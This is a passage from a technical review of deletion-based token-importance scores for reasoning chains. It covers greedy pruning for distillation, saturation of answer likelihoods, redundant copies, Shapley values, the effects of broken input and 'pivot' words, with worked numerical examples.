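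The result with the weaker pruner rules out a simple version of this explanation. In that experiment, Llama2-7B was both the pruner and the student. If students learned best from text they could predict easily, pruning by the student's own likelihoods should have worked best, but it worked worse than pruning by the teacher's. Another version could still be true. Text that a strong model can predict easily may be more mathematically regular, and the likelihoods from Llama2-7B, which solves a quarter of these problems on its own, may not reflect that regularity.

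Both pruners deleted pronouns early, but the weaker one kept more names and deleted more grammatical words. Singh and Hakkani-Tür infer that good training chains need the right balance of ordinary language as well as their equations. Both pruners favoured symbols, yet their chains differed in accuracy, which is partial evidence that protecting symbols does not fully explain accuracy. The evidence is only partial because the pruners might also have kept different symbols.

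The paper also suggests that stronger models might give more reliable rankings, which would make the patterns clearer at larger scales. This is based on one comparison between two 7-billion-parameter models. The experiments did not include the long chains of newer reasoning models.

### Can attention predict the scores?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür offer a second kind of evidence, which doesn't involve students. If a model's internal activity already encodes which tokens are important, a simple predictor should be able to predict the deletion scores from that activity without deleting anything.

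A small two-layer neural network learned to predict each reasoning token's post-deletion likelihood from the average attention the token received from later tokens in each attention head. Attention heads are parallel components within a layer that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Llama3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 numbers per token. After training on 200 GSM8K examples, the network's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the true values on 1,000 other examples, where 1 is a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

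The paper doesn't specify whether the correlation was computed within each chain and then averaged, or computed once over the pooled tokens from all 1,000 chains. Only the first method tests whether attention can rank the tokens within a chain.

Pooling could inflate the figure because the target is the post-deletion likelihood and not the drop. For token i in chain j,

Lᵢⱼ = Bⱼ − dᵢⱼ

where Bⱼ is the baseline for the full chain and dᵢⱼ is the drop. Under the joint objective, B varies greatly between chains, if only because some are longer. At an average surprisal of 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token chain scores 10 nats lower than a 200-token one. Most single deletions change the score by much less.

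Suppose a predictor knows the average score of each chain and nothing about its individual tokens. It gives every token in a chain the same value. Its pooled correlation with the true scores is then

r = √(V_between / (V_between + V_within))

where V_between is the variance of the chains' average scores and V_within is the variance of scores inside a chain. This reaches 0.88 when V_between is about 3.4 times V_within. In standard deviations, the chains would have to differ from one another less than twice as much as the tokens within them do. With baselines 10 nats apart, that is easily possible.

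The predictor could also infer a chain's length from its inputs. In each attention head, a token's attention weights over itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1. In a longer text, that total is spread over more tokens, so the average weight per token is lower.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür say, however, that they trained the network to maximise Pearson correlation because this emphasises relative importance over absolute scale. That reason makes most sense if they computed the correlation within each chain, but they may not have. Correlating the predictions with the drops in likelihood separately for each chain would remove the problem.

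Even a within-chain correlation of 0.88 would need to be compared with the results of simpler predictors. Digits and pronouns have very different pruning ranks, so a predictor that used only each token's category might do fairly well. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* makes a similar comparison for whole reasoning steps. The researchers trained probes, small predictors that use a model's internal activations, to identify the important steps. They found that the activations carried more information about importance than the chain's tokens did.

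H2O also ranks tokens by attention, but it uses attention differently from the trained network, so its poor results don't contradict the high correlation. H2O gives every head the same weight, while the trained network can give more weight to the few heads that matter. H2O also sums attention over all later positions, which gives early tokens more chances to accumulate it, whereas the network uses averages.

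### Does good training material show that the tokens were needed?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür reason that training should work well if pruning has kept the functionally important tokens. Training did work well, but that alone doesn't show that the teacher needed the surviving tokens to reach its answer.

Zhao and colleagues' results show why that step is risky. On MATH-500, two models trained on MIST's shortened chains did better on average than the same models trained on full chains. A shortened chain contains no information that the full chain lacks, so retained information can't explain the improvement. Shorter chains may be easier to imitate, or may leave fewer opportunities for error when the model writes its own. If such effects can raise accuracy above the full-chain level, they can also contribute to a gap in accuracy between two pruning methods.

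Student and teacher models may also need different tokens. Qwen2.5-7B solves 91% of GSM8K problems and might be able to compute a step such as 48/2 without writing it down. Llama2-7B solves 25% and may benefit greatly from learning to write out every calculation. Equations would then be excellent training material even if the teacher's answer hardly depended on them.

The choice of chains also limits the conclusion, because short, correct solutions contain few false starts or abandoned attempts, where a measure of importance might be most useful.

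#### Asking the original model

A more direct test would give the teacher the question and its own pruned chain and let it write the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür report no such test, although it would take little compute, since the model only has to generate a few tokens per chain. The test would need to be compared with two controls, one with a chain pruned at random to the same length and one with no chain at all, in case the teacher can answer from the question alone.

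Zhao and colleagues ran a test closer to this on 100 MATH chains with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They kept the tokens with the highest necessity, their measure of how far the answer's likelihood falls when they erase a token's internal state. At every length they tried, these tokens did better than tokens chosen at random or by position. This shows that a token-level ranking can pass a test that uses no student, but they tested their own ranking, not the one greedy pruning produces.

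Two other studies remove reasoning tokens and test the effect on the model doing the reasoning, so their results don't depend on what is easy for a weaker model to learn. *Less is Not Worse* removed groups of tokens and found that the middle of a chain was the most redundant part, while the earlier and later parts were crucial for the final answer. *Think Clearly* (2025) inserts an instruction to stop thinking, measures how much attention each earlier token receives from the end-of-thinking token, and removes parts of the reasoning that receive little. It reports that this improved performance. Greedy pruning's ranking could be tested the same way.

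#### Removing tokens and retraining

The distillation experiment resembles an older test for image classifiers called remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. The researcher blanks out the pixels that a method ranks as most important in both the training and test images, then trains a new classifier on the altered training images and tests it on the altered test images. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. Without retraining, any deletion test is ambiguous, since the existing classifier might fail on blanked-out images simply because it has never seen any.

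Distillation shares that advantage, since the students adapt to broken text during training. But remove-and-retrain deletes pixels from the input, which a classifier can't recover at test time, while distillation deletes tokens from the reasoning chain, which is part of the output. The student reads the complete question and writes its own chain, so it can restore a missing relation such as "half" from the question. If a deletion does no harm, the token may have been unimportant, or the student may have been able to replace it easily.

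Singh and Hakkani-Tür delete the least important tokens and check that students still learn well. The opposite test would be to delete the most important tokens and check that students learn much worse than they do after random deletion. This would need a longer pruning run that also ranks the surviving tokens. It would help to show whether the order is meaningful among those tokens, which should include the needed ones.

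#### Chains in which the needed tokens are known

Training results can't directly show whether a ranking is right, because nobody has an independent list of the necessary tokens in a GSM8K chain. A synthetic task could provide one. For instance, a program could generate problems about two shopkeepers, ask only for the total sales of one, and write a chain that works out both totals. Every token in the other shopkeeper's calculation would then be logically unnecessary. If the numbers were large enough that the model couldn't answer without the chain, a researcher could count how many unnecessary tokens the ranking deletes before it deletes a necessary one.

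Singh and Hakkani-Tür did not run a test of this kind. GSM8K is a poor substitute because most calculations in a short, correct solution are relevant to its answer, so a method that keeps all symbols will look much like one that keeps only the needed ones. The two-shopkeeper task would distinguish the two methods. The joint objective might do badly on it, because the digits of an irrelevant calculation are just as predictable as those of a relevant one and help predict one another in the same way. The answer-only objective should make the irrelevant digits easier to delete.

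Ordinary problems can also provide an outside standard if researchers define importance by experiment. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this for scores used in reinforcement learning. The experiment replaces one token in a correct chain with the model's second choice, then has the model rewrite everything after it. A token counts as critical if the change affects the outcome. Across 500 chains from Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's two importance scores identified many more of the critical tokens than a ranking by entropy did.

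Researchers could compare greedy pruning's ranks with the same labels, but disagreement would be hard to interpret. Post-deletion likelihood keeps the later text fixed, so it could rank a critical token as unimportant and still correctly identify which tokens the finished chain depends on.

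## When does a needed token cause no drop?

Deleting a token can leave the answer's likelihood almost unchanged even if the solution depends on that token's content. This happens when the model can get the answer another way. The chain may already contain the result before the scored answer begins, it may contain a second copy of the deleted content, or the model may be able to answer from the question alone. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

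### The chain has already stated the answer

The clip chain ends with "48 + 24 = 72", and the scored text that follows is "72". A model can predict it without doing the addition, by copying the number it has just read. As long as the stated 72 remains, the answer's likelihood is saturated, meaning that it is so close to certainty that single deletions earlier in the chain barely change it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to design an experiment around this problem in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested whether a chain's exact wording carried hidden information by having a language model paraphrase it. A chain almost always states its answer in the last steps, so paraphrasing the whole chain would have given the answer away. They therefore paraphrased only the beginning and let the model write the rest again.

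Saturation also shrinks the score. For a one-token answer with probability p, let z be the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Then

log p = −log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ −e^(−z) when z is large

Suppose a deletion lowers the answer's log-odds by 2. If the answer's probability was 0.5, it falls to 0.12, a drop of 1.43 nats in log-probability. If it was 0.9999, it falls to 0.9993, a drop of 0.0006 nats, over 2,000 times smaller. The order of the tokens within one chain stays the same, because log-probability rises and falls with log-odds, but the differences between tokens can become as small as rounding error.

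Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured saturation in four small models on GSM8K. Two are ordinary Qwen2.5 models, and two are the same sizes but were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The loss in the table is the answer's negative log-likelihood.

| Model | Answer loss with the chain (nats) | Rise in loss without the chain (nats) | Accuracy lost by pruning with the answer score (points) |
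|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 32.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | −1.1 (unresolved) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00362 | 1.24 | 20.5 (unresolved) |

If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the models typically assign an answer token a probability above 0.996 with the chain and between 0.19 and 0.29 without it.

The last column comes from an experiment on compressing models. Mishra scored each attention head by replacing its output with an average value and recording how much the loss rose on a chosen set of tokens. The lowest-scoring heads were then removed, about an eighth of the total in the 1.5-billion-parameter models. When the chosen tokens were the final answer, the pruned models solved far fewer problems than when they were the reasoning. The gap was positive in all five repetitions for both smaller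 models. The 7-billion-parameter models had only three repetitions each, and both confidence intervals include zero. (The paper's list of targets describes the reasoning target, too, as "final-answer tokens". This appears to be a misprint, since the abstract, results and recommendations all describe it as scoring the reasoning.)

Mishra removed heads rather than tokens, so applying the result to token deletion is an inference. The inference is strong for saturation itself, because the loss is already near zero for the intact chain and its answer, before anything is removed. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also used Qwen2.5-7B, as their main teacher, and the same benchmark, so their answer-only objective probably started from a similarly saturated baseline. That would help explain why it deleted the different categories of token at more similar rates.

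The accuracy figures are harder to apply here, because saturation can't fully explain them. Mishra also tried scoring the answer with the whole chain removed. That target isn't saturated, yet pruning with it lowered accuracy about as much as pruning with the saturated score, by 27.6 and 35.9 points in the two smaller models. A pruned model still has to write a chain at test time, and only the reasoning target directly protects the heads that write it. Consistent with this, models pruned with the saturated score produced an answer in a recognisable format only 56–64% of the time, against over 97% for the reasoning target.

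### Another copy of the content survives

In the clip chain, deleting one mention of 24 barely lowered the answer's probability. Suppose that deleting both lowers it to 0.55.

| Mentions of "24" left | P(answer = 72) | Log-likelihood (nats) | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 | −0.0202 | none |
| Either one | 0.97 | −0.0305 | 0.010 |
| Neither | 0.55 | −0.5978 | 0.578 |

The two leave-one-out scores add up to 0.02 nats, while deleting both mentions of 24 causes a drop 28 times as large. Each score is correct for its own deletion, but together they give the false impression that the chain doesn't need the 24.

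The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, avoids this. Imagine restoring the deleted tokens one at a time, in every possible order. A token's Shapley value is the average gain at the moment it returns. For a set N of n tokens, let v(S) be the answer's log-likelihood when only the tokens in S are present and the rest of the chain is unchanged. Then

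φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S return before token i. With two mentions, each comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so

φ = ½(−0.0305 + 0.5978) + ½(−0.0202 + 0.0305) = ½(0.5673) + ½(0.0103) = 0.289

Each mention gets 0.289 nats, and the two values add up to the full 0.578.

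Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, applied this rule to reasoning chains for the same reason. If a model reads a value from several places in a text and in effect uses the most common one, changing any one of them hardly affects its output. Gao replaced the numbers in an example chain with underscores to estimate how much each one contributed to the prediction of each later number. GPT-4's prediction of the 3 in a subtraction, for instance, depended heavily on the "23 − 20" before it.

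Gao also found that stronger models spread the credit more widely. The average entropy of the shares was 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. This is roughly equivalent to dividing the credit equally among 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers. If the pattern is general, leave-one-out scores will miss more needed tokens as models improve. However, these figures come from a single example, and Gao describes the analysis as less rigorous than he would have liked.

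One reader of the post objected that Shapley values treat tokens as if they could be added in any order, although order matters in text. Another pointed out that copying a number takes almost no computation, so it is neither surprising nor worrying if deleting one copy barely affects a model's prediction. In the clip chain, the first 24 is the result of a division and the second repeats it, yet both get a Shapley value of 0.289. These values show that the 24 matters to the prediction, but they don't distinguish the computed result from its copy.

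Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for whole chains, because the number of subsets doubles with every token and exceeds a billion at thirty tokens. A researcher can sample random orders instead, but each order for a 250-token chain takes about 250 forward passes, so 64 orders take about as many passes as greedily pruning the chain to 70% of its length. Grouping tokens into larger units reduces the computation. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues) assigns Shapley values to whole mathematical expressions and uses sampling to reduce the computation further. It studies worked examples placed in a prompt rather than chains that the model writes for itself.

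#### Checking only the extremes

A method that needs less computation tests each unit in two settings, with its context intact and with its context damaged. One mention of 24 has a necessity of 0.010 nats, measured in the intact context, and a sufficiency of 0.567 nats, measured in the damaged context. With only two copies, the average of these values equals the Shapley value.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues, who are not the group behind MIST, do this for reasoning steps. They add small random offsets to the numbers in a step, in the text before it, or in both, and ask the model for its answer immediately after the step. Their score averages the absolute sizes of the two effects on the answer's probability. Steps often scored high on one effect and low on the other, so a test of necessity alone would have missed some steps that could affect the answer.

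Testing a token both with everything else intact and with everything else removed can still miss a needed token. Suppose the model can find the answer only if the context includes the 48 and at least one of two mentions of 24. Deleting one mention of 24 causes no drop because the other can replace it, and restoring it alone doesn't help because the 48 is missing, so it scores zero in both settings. Its Shapley value is a sixth of the total, because it makes the difference in only one of the six possible orders of restoration, when the 48 is restored first and the other 24 last.

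#### Long chains repeat themselves

The clip chain has one spare copy of one number. Reasoning models write much longer chains and often check their own work, so they may repeat an entire solution. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer after each reasoning step. Between 41% and 52% of their tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one, and the models used them to verify, rephrase and rederive the answer. If a derivation appears twice, deleting a token from the first version may have no effect because the second is still there.

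In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that the answer usually becomes stable in one jump. They cut chains off after each sentence, forced an answer, and marked the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. This "commitment boundary" came after 13–23% of the chain in Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered a fifth of its numbers.

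The early numbers clearly mattered in that second test, but the test also removed all the later text, which a deletion score leaves in place. The closest equivalent to a deletion score would be to corrupt the early numbers and keep the clean remainder, but the paper doesn't report that condition. If the remainder repeats the solution, many of the answers that changed in the second test might not change in this one. Tokens that determined the answer while the model was writing the chain could then show no drop when they are deleted from the finished chain.

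### The model can answer without the chain

Sometimes the chain doesn't repeat the deleted information, but the model can work it out from the question. A model that can halve 48 and add the result without writing out the intermediate value doesn't need "48/2 = 24" in the chain, even if the written argument depends on that step.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its reasoning chain by cutting the chain short and asking for the answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. On addition problems, models also relied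 on their chains less as they got larger, and as the sums got easier.

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning chain even when the chain barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed the answer more often than on any other set except AQuA. Deletion scores could therefore be large on a chain that hardly helps.

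These chains averaged four sentences, and the models were not trained to reason at length. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on current reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and several sizes of Qwen3. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer stayed the same throughout the chain in 50–68% of cases. On mathematics problems with mostly numeric answers, it did so in 8–31%. Part of this gap may come from the format, since a guess among four options will often match the final answer by chance.

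An unchanged answer also doesn't guarantee small drops. If the chain raises the probability of the model's first choice from 0.4 to 0.99, the answer stays the same while its log-likelihood rises by 0.91 nats. Deleting parts of the chain could reverse some of that gain.

Even among multiple-choice questions, difficulty has a large effect on how early a forced answer matches the final one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, an answer forced at the start of the chain usually matched the final one. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, early answers matched about as often as guesses would, and the match improved as the chain went on. Among DeepSeek models of different sizes tested on MMLU-Redux, the final answer was generally readable from the larger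 models' internal activity earlier in the chain.

The set of problems that models can solve without writing out a chain of thought (CoT) is also growing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures this by how long a person would need for the problems that a model solves half the time. Its *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* put this figure at 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, and found that the figure was doubling about every nine months. Redwood's later *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covered more kinds of task and found a doubling time of about a year. Models may therefore stop needing a chain of thought on benchmarks where they need one today.

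This is probably a smaller problem than saturation for Singh and Hakkani-Tür's experiments. Mishra's figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B typically gives each answer token on GSM8K a probability of about 0.29 without the chain, so the chain contributes a great deal on average. But the problems vary widely in difficulty, and the pruning experiments used every question the teacher had solved, including any it could have solved without the chain.

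Even when a model does need its chain, it may not need every number to be right. Gao changed one random number in each of GPT-4's correct GSM8K chains by up to 3 and had the model rewrite everything after it. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and 65% of the time on problems it couldn't solve without a chain, so prior knowledge of the answer doesn't explain the result. The model may have corrected the wrong number using the question and the remaining text. It might restore a deleted number in the same way.

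### Which remedies help?

When the model predicts the second 24 in the clip chain, the first is the only copy in its context, so a score that includes the later reasoning as well as the answer gives the first mention credit that the answer-only score misses. Wei and colleagues' step-level method includes the later reasoning by relating each step to the probability of the steps after it. The joint objective also includes it, but subtracts the deleted token's own surprisal, which has nothing to do with copies. Adding only the later support and the answer support would avoid that subtraction.

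This remedy avoids saturation and much of the redundancy, but it can give tokens high scores even when the answer doesn't depend on the chain. A model that can produce the answer without the chain can still use each line of a solution to predict the next, so the tokens would score well for making later lines more predictable.

If the stated 72 is removed first, the model has to add 48 and 24 when it answers, so deleting either number may then lower the answer's likelihood. In a long chain, the researcher would have to find every place where the answer appears. Cutting the chain at the commitment boundary would remove the later repetitions, but the boundary sentence may itself state the answer. Deleting every matching number is also risky, because the same value may also be an intermediate result.

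The remaining text then tests whether the model can do the last step without writing it out, which is a slightly different question. If it can't, the answer will be unlikely whatever else the chain contains, and single deletions may again reveal little. Mishra's control shows the risk of removing too much, since removing the whole chain ended the saturation but didn't give a better guide to pruning. Each mention of 24 can also still make up for the deletion of the other.

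A researcher can **delete groups of tokens** together. Deleting both mentions of 24 reveals the 0.578 nats that the single deletions miss. Choosing the groups is difficult, because a 250-token chain has 31,125 pairs and a repeated result may have more than two copies. Deleting every mention of the same number is a sensible rule for arithmetic, but it would miss "two dozen" and leave "half as many", from which the model can work out the 24 again. Deleting a large group also damages the text more, and that damage may cause part of the drop. To test an intermediate result, a researcher could combine this with the previous remedy and delete every 24 from a chain that no longer states the 72.

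One remedy is to rescore the remaining tokens after each deletion, as greedy pruning already does. Once one 24 is gone, the drop from deleting the other rises from 0.010 to 0.567 nats, so the algorithm will tend to keep it. This protects the content but makes individual token ranks hard to interpret. Two equally useful mentions can end up at opposite ends of the ranking because their scores differed slightly in the round when the first was deleted.

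Rescoring doesn't prevent copying either. Under the answer-only objective, the algorithm could delete the whole calculation and keep the stated 72, with little loss of likelihood at any point. A student would learn very little from such a chain. This might be one reason answer-only pruning produced weaker students, but Singh and Hakkani-Tür don't report how often pruning deleted the calculation before the stated answer.

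Of the remedies, only a **comparison with no chain at all** can detect that the model didn't need the chain. It involves computing the answer's likelihood from the question alone, which takes one extra forward pass per question. Scalena and colleagues used this baseline to filter their data, dropping every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without it, along with those that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining chains demonstrably help the model, so a near-zero drop is more likely to reflect saturation or redundancy. Going by Datta and colleagues' figures, though, the filter could discard around half of a typical multiple-choice set and leave mostly the harder questions.

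## When does an irrelevant token cause a large drop?

Deleting a comma from a reasoning chain can sharply lower the likelihood of the text after it, even though the comma contains no fact or calculation. The deletion breaks the grammar, shifts the position of every later token and may remove a cue about what kind of text comes next, and the score combines all these effects. Some other drops occur because the model uses the token, although a person could follow the argument without it.

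### What a deletion changes besides the content

The most mechanical side effect falls on the very next token. Suppose the model gave the deleted token a probability of p. After the deletion, the next token stands in the same position and follows the same text, so the model still assigns p to the token that is gone. At most 1 − p remains for all other tokens. Unless the two tokens are identical,

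surprisal of the next token after the deletion ≥ −log(1 − p)

If the model assigned a comma 99% probability, the word after it can have a probability of at most 1% in the comma's place. Deleting the comma therefore gives that word a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats, regardless of what the comma contributed to the argument.

This matters most for the joint objective, which counts the rise in the next word's surprisal as a loss and offsets it only by the comma's own surprisal of 0.01 nats. Very predictable tokens therefore tend to have large joint drops, and such tokens are common. Wang and colleagues' entropy figures imply that the model's top choice had a probability above 0.998 at about half of the positions in their chains. Deleting such a token gives the next one a surprisal of more than 6 nats. By this standard, the invented later-support values for the comma and the 24 in the clip example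 are too low, and realistic values would keep both in the chain even longer.

The answer-only objective has the same problem at the end of the chain. Suppose the clip chain ends with the word "Answer" and a colon, and the scored answer is a single number. Its log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log P(72) = log P(a number comes next) + log P(72, given that a number comes next)

The values in this table are invented.

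| Token deleted | P(a number comes next) | P(72, given a number) | P(72) | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | none |
| The stated "72" | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| The colon | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

When the colon is deleted, the model gives numbers only half of the probability because a colon is likely to come next. The probability that a number would be 72 is unchanged, but deleting the colon still causes a larger drop than deleting the stated 72. Scoring only the probability of 72 among numbers would give the colon a drop of zero and leave the drop for the stated 72 at 0.49. The fixed prompt in *Echoes within the Reasoning* serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the cue outside the text from which the researcher deletes.

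Deleting a token can also change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations replace the deleted token with a baseline token to keep the text's length or tokenization stable.

### Can a score on broken text explain the intact text?

The objection that deletion produces unnatural input predates the work on reasoning chains. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input as long as its prediction stayed the same. Greedy pruning under the answer-only objective works much the same way.

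A reading-comprehension model read a passage and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Given the same passage and only the word "did" from the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across the whole reading-comprehension set, the shortened questions averaged 2.3 words, and people scored 32 on them, compared with 81 on the full questions.

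In most of these cases, deleting a needed word caused no drop, but the scores for the remaining words also became erratic. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after two. Feng and colleagues attributed this to models being overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, and fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the shortened questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not change much afterward. The shortened questions grew to an average of 5.0 words, and people found them easier to answer.

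An irrelevant word can also look important because deleting it makes the sentence ungrammatical. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that treats ungrammatical film reviews as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting a word can make the sentence ungrammatical and flip the label. Many words therefore look important whether or not they express an opinion. In a negative review, deleting a word leaves the label unchanged, so no word looks important.

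Their remedy adapts Zintgraf and colleagues' averaging method to text, with a language model supplying the replacements, such as "classic" or "failure":

relevance of word i = f(x) − Σ_w P(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place of word i)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label for the text x. For each sentence, Harbecke and Alt correlated these scores with deletion scores. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is unsurprising, because deleting a word tends to make a sentence ungrammatical, which is what the classifier is looking for. The results show that the scores depend heavily on how a token is removed, but Harbecke and Alt had no independent standard for judging which scores were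 right. The remedy also has a drawback for arithmetic, because a good language model would nearly always put 24 back after "48/2 =", so the 24 would score close to zero.

Hooker and colleagues had justified remove-and-retrain on the grounds that a drop on unfamiliar input is ambiguous. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued that the cause of the drop is clear for a single trained model, because the researcher removed some words and the prediction changed. The problem they identified is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, arbitrary factors such as the model's random starting weights also affect the output, and therefore the score.

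Hase and colleagues then compared how much different ways of removing tokens disturb a model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from the inputs of two kinds of text classifier. Cutting tokens out of the text left accuracy up to 4.7 percentage points lower than blocking the model's attention to them. Averaging over plausible replacements was worse, often leaving accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This counts against Harbecke and Alt's remedy, at least when many tokens are missing at once.

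They addressed this by training models on both complete inputs and inputs with gaps, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on inputs with gaps by up to 22.9 points. Comparing these models with ordinary ones also gives some idea of how much of a drop comes from unfamiliar input. On a set of yes/no questions about passages, they searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The average reduction was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for those trained on gaps. Training on gaps could also teach a model to spread its reliance over more words, which may explain part of the difference.

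These classifiers were much smaller than the models that write reasoning chains today. Large language models train on huge amounts of text, including text with typos, so one missing word should affect them less. But greedy pruning removes many tokens. At a keep fraction of 0.7, it makes its last deletions when nearly 30% of the tokens are already gone, which is within the range that Hase and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning the pruner on chains with gaps might make its scores steadier, but the scores would then come from a different model than the one that wrote the chains.

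### Filler that the model uses

A large drop from deleting a comma may occur because the model was using the comma, and not as a side effect of the deletion. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested language models on tasks that need specialist knowledge or a long context, and found that they consistently performed worse when articles, punctuation and common function words were removed from the text. The researchers concluded that models often store information about the context at the positions of such tokens. Studies reviewed in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) also suggest that punctuation helps models keep track of context or serves as an attention sink, a position that draws attention regardless of the token's meaning.

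If this is right, the comma after "48 clips in April" might hold a summary of the clause that later tokens use. The model would then need the comma for its computation, even though the argument is valid without it. But removing all the punctuation from a text also makes it less natural, so the experiment can't separate the loss due to missing information from the loss due to damaged grammar.

### Words that change the next word

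Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, looked for influential but irrelevant words inside reasoning chains. They took each word of a chain as a target, deleted one earlier word at a time, and compared the model's predictions for the target's first token before and after the deletion. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, P and Q:

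JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over tokens drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. It covers the whole vocabulary, whereas a likelihood drop concerns only the token in the text.

Deleting a word can shift probability between tokens the model would never have written, so Jiang and colleagues added a stricter test. A word is a pivot if deleting it changes the model's most probable next token and if the token in the chain is the top choice either before or after the deletion. They then showed the same model the problem and the chain so far, marked the pivot word, and asked whether deleting it would change the next word.

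They tested two Qwen-3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and two Gemma-3 models, with 12 and 27 billion, on 100 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Qwen models wrongly answered that nothing would change for 31.3–79.7% of pivot words, and the Gemma models did so for 10.7–46.4%. Larger models did no better overall. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model made this error at a higher rate than the smaller one on two of the three sets and at the same rate on the third.

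Jiang and colleagues describe these pivot words as ones whose relevance the model denies, but a "no" answer shows only that the model mispredicted its own next word, not that it judged the word irrelevant to the problem. Human raters provide better evidence of irrelevance. They judged 87% of 150 such words superfluous to the reasoning step.

That figure is limited because the raters were three of the paper's authors, each word got only one rating, and the model had already dismissed all 150 words. Because of that selection, the figure can't show whether the raters would also have called most other pivot words superfluous. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, human and model verdicts on pivot words agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

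#### A change of wording or a change of reasoning?

A pivot word may change only how the model phrases a point. In the paper's main example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had written "completely safe and harmless. While they are not a", and its most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4%. When Jiang and colleagues deleted an "and" that came 17 words earlier, the probability of "complete" fell to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most probable next word, at 12.1%. The two words had similar probabilities before the deletion, and either could continue the sentence without changing the rest of the argument.

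The log-likelihood of "complete" fell by log(14.4/8.5), or 0.53 nats, slightly more than the answer's fell in the clip example when the stated 72 was deleted. The joint objective would count this drop as evidence that "and" matters to later tokens, although the drop may reflect only style. The answer-only objective would not count it unless the answer's likelihood also changed.

A small difference in wording can still lead a model to write a different solution. In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues suppressed one word of the prompt and had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite its GSM8K solution. In 54.7% of the affected solutions, the first difference was an ordinary word rather than a number, a name or a logical term. Most of the changes in wording had no consequence, but a language model rated 29.4% of the solutions as substantively different, and 23.0% reached a different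 final answer.

### Suppressing the most influential words

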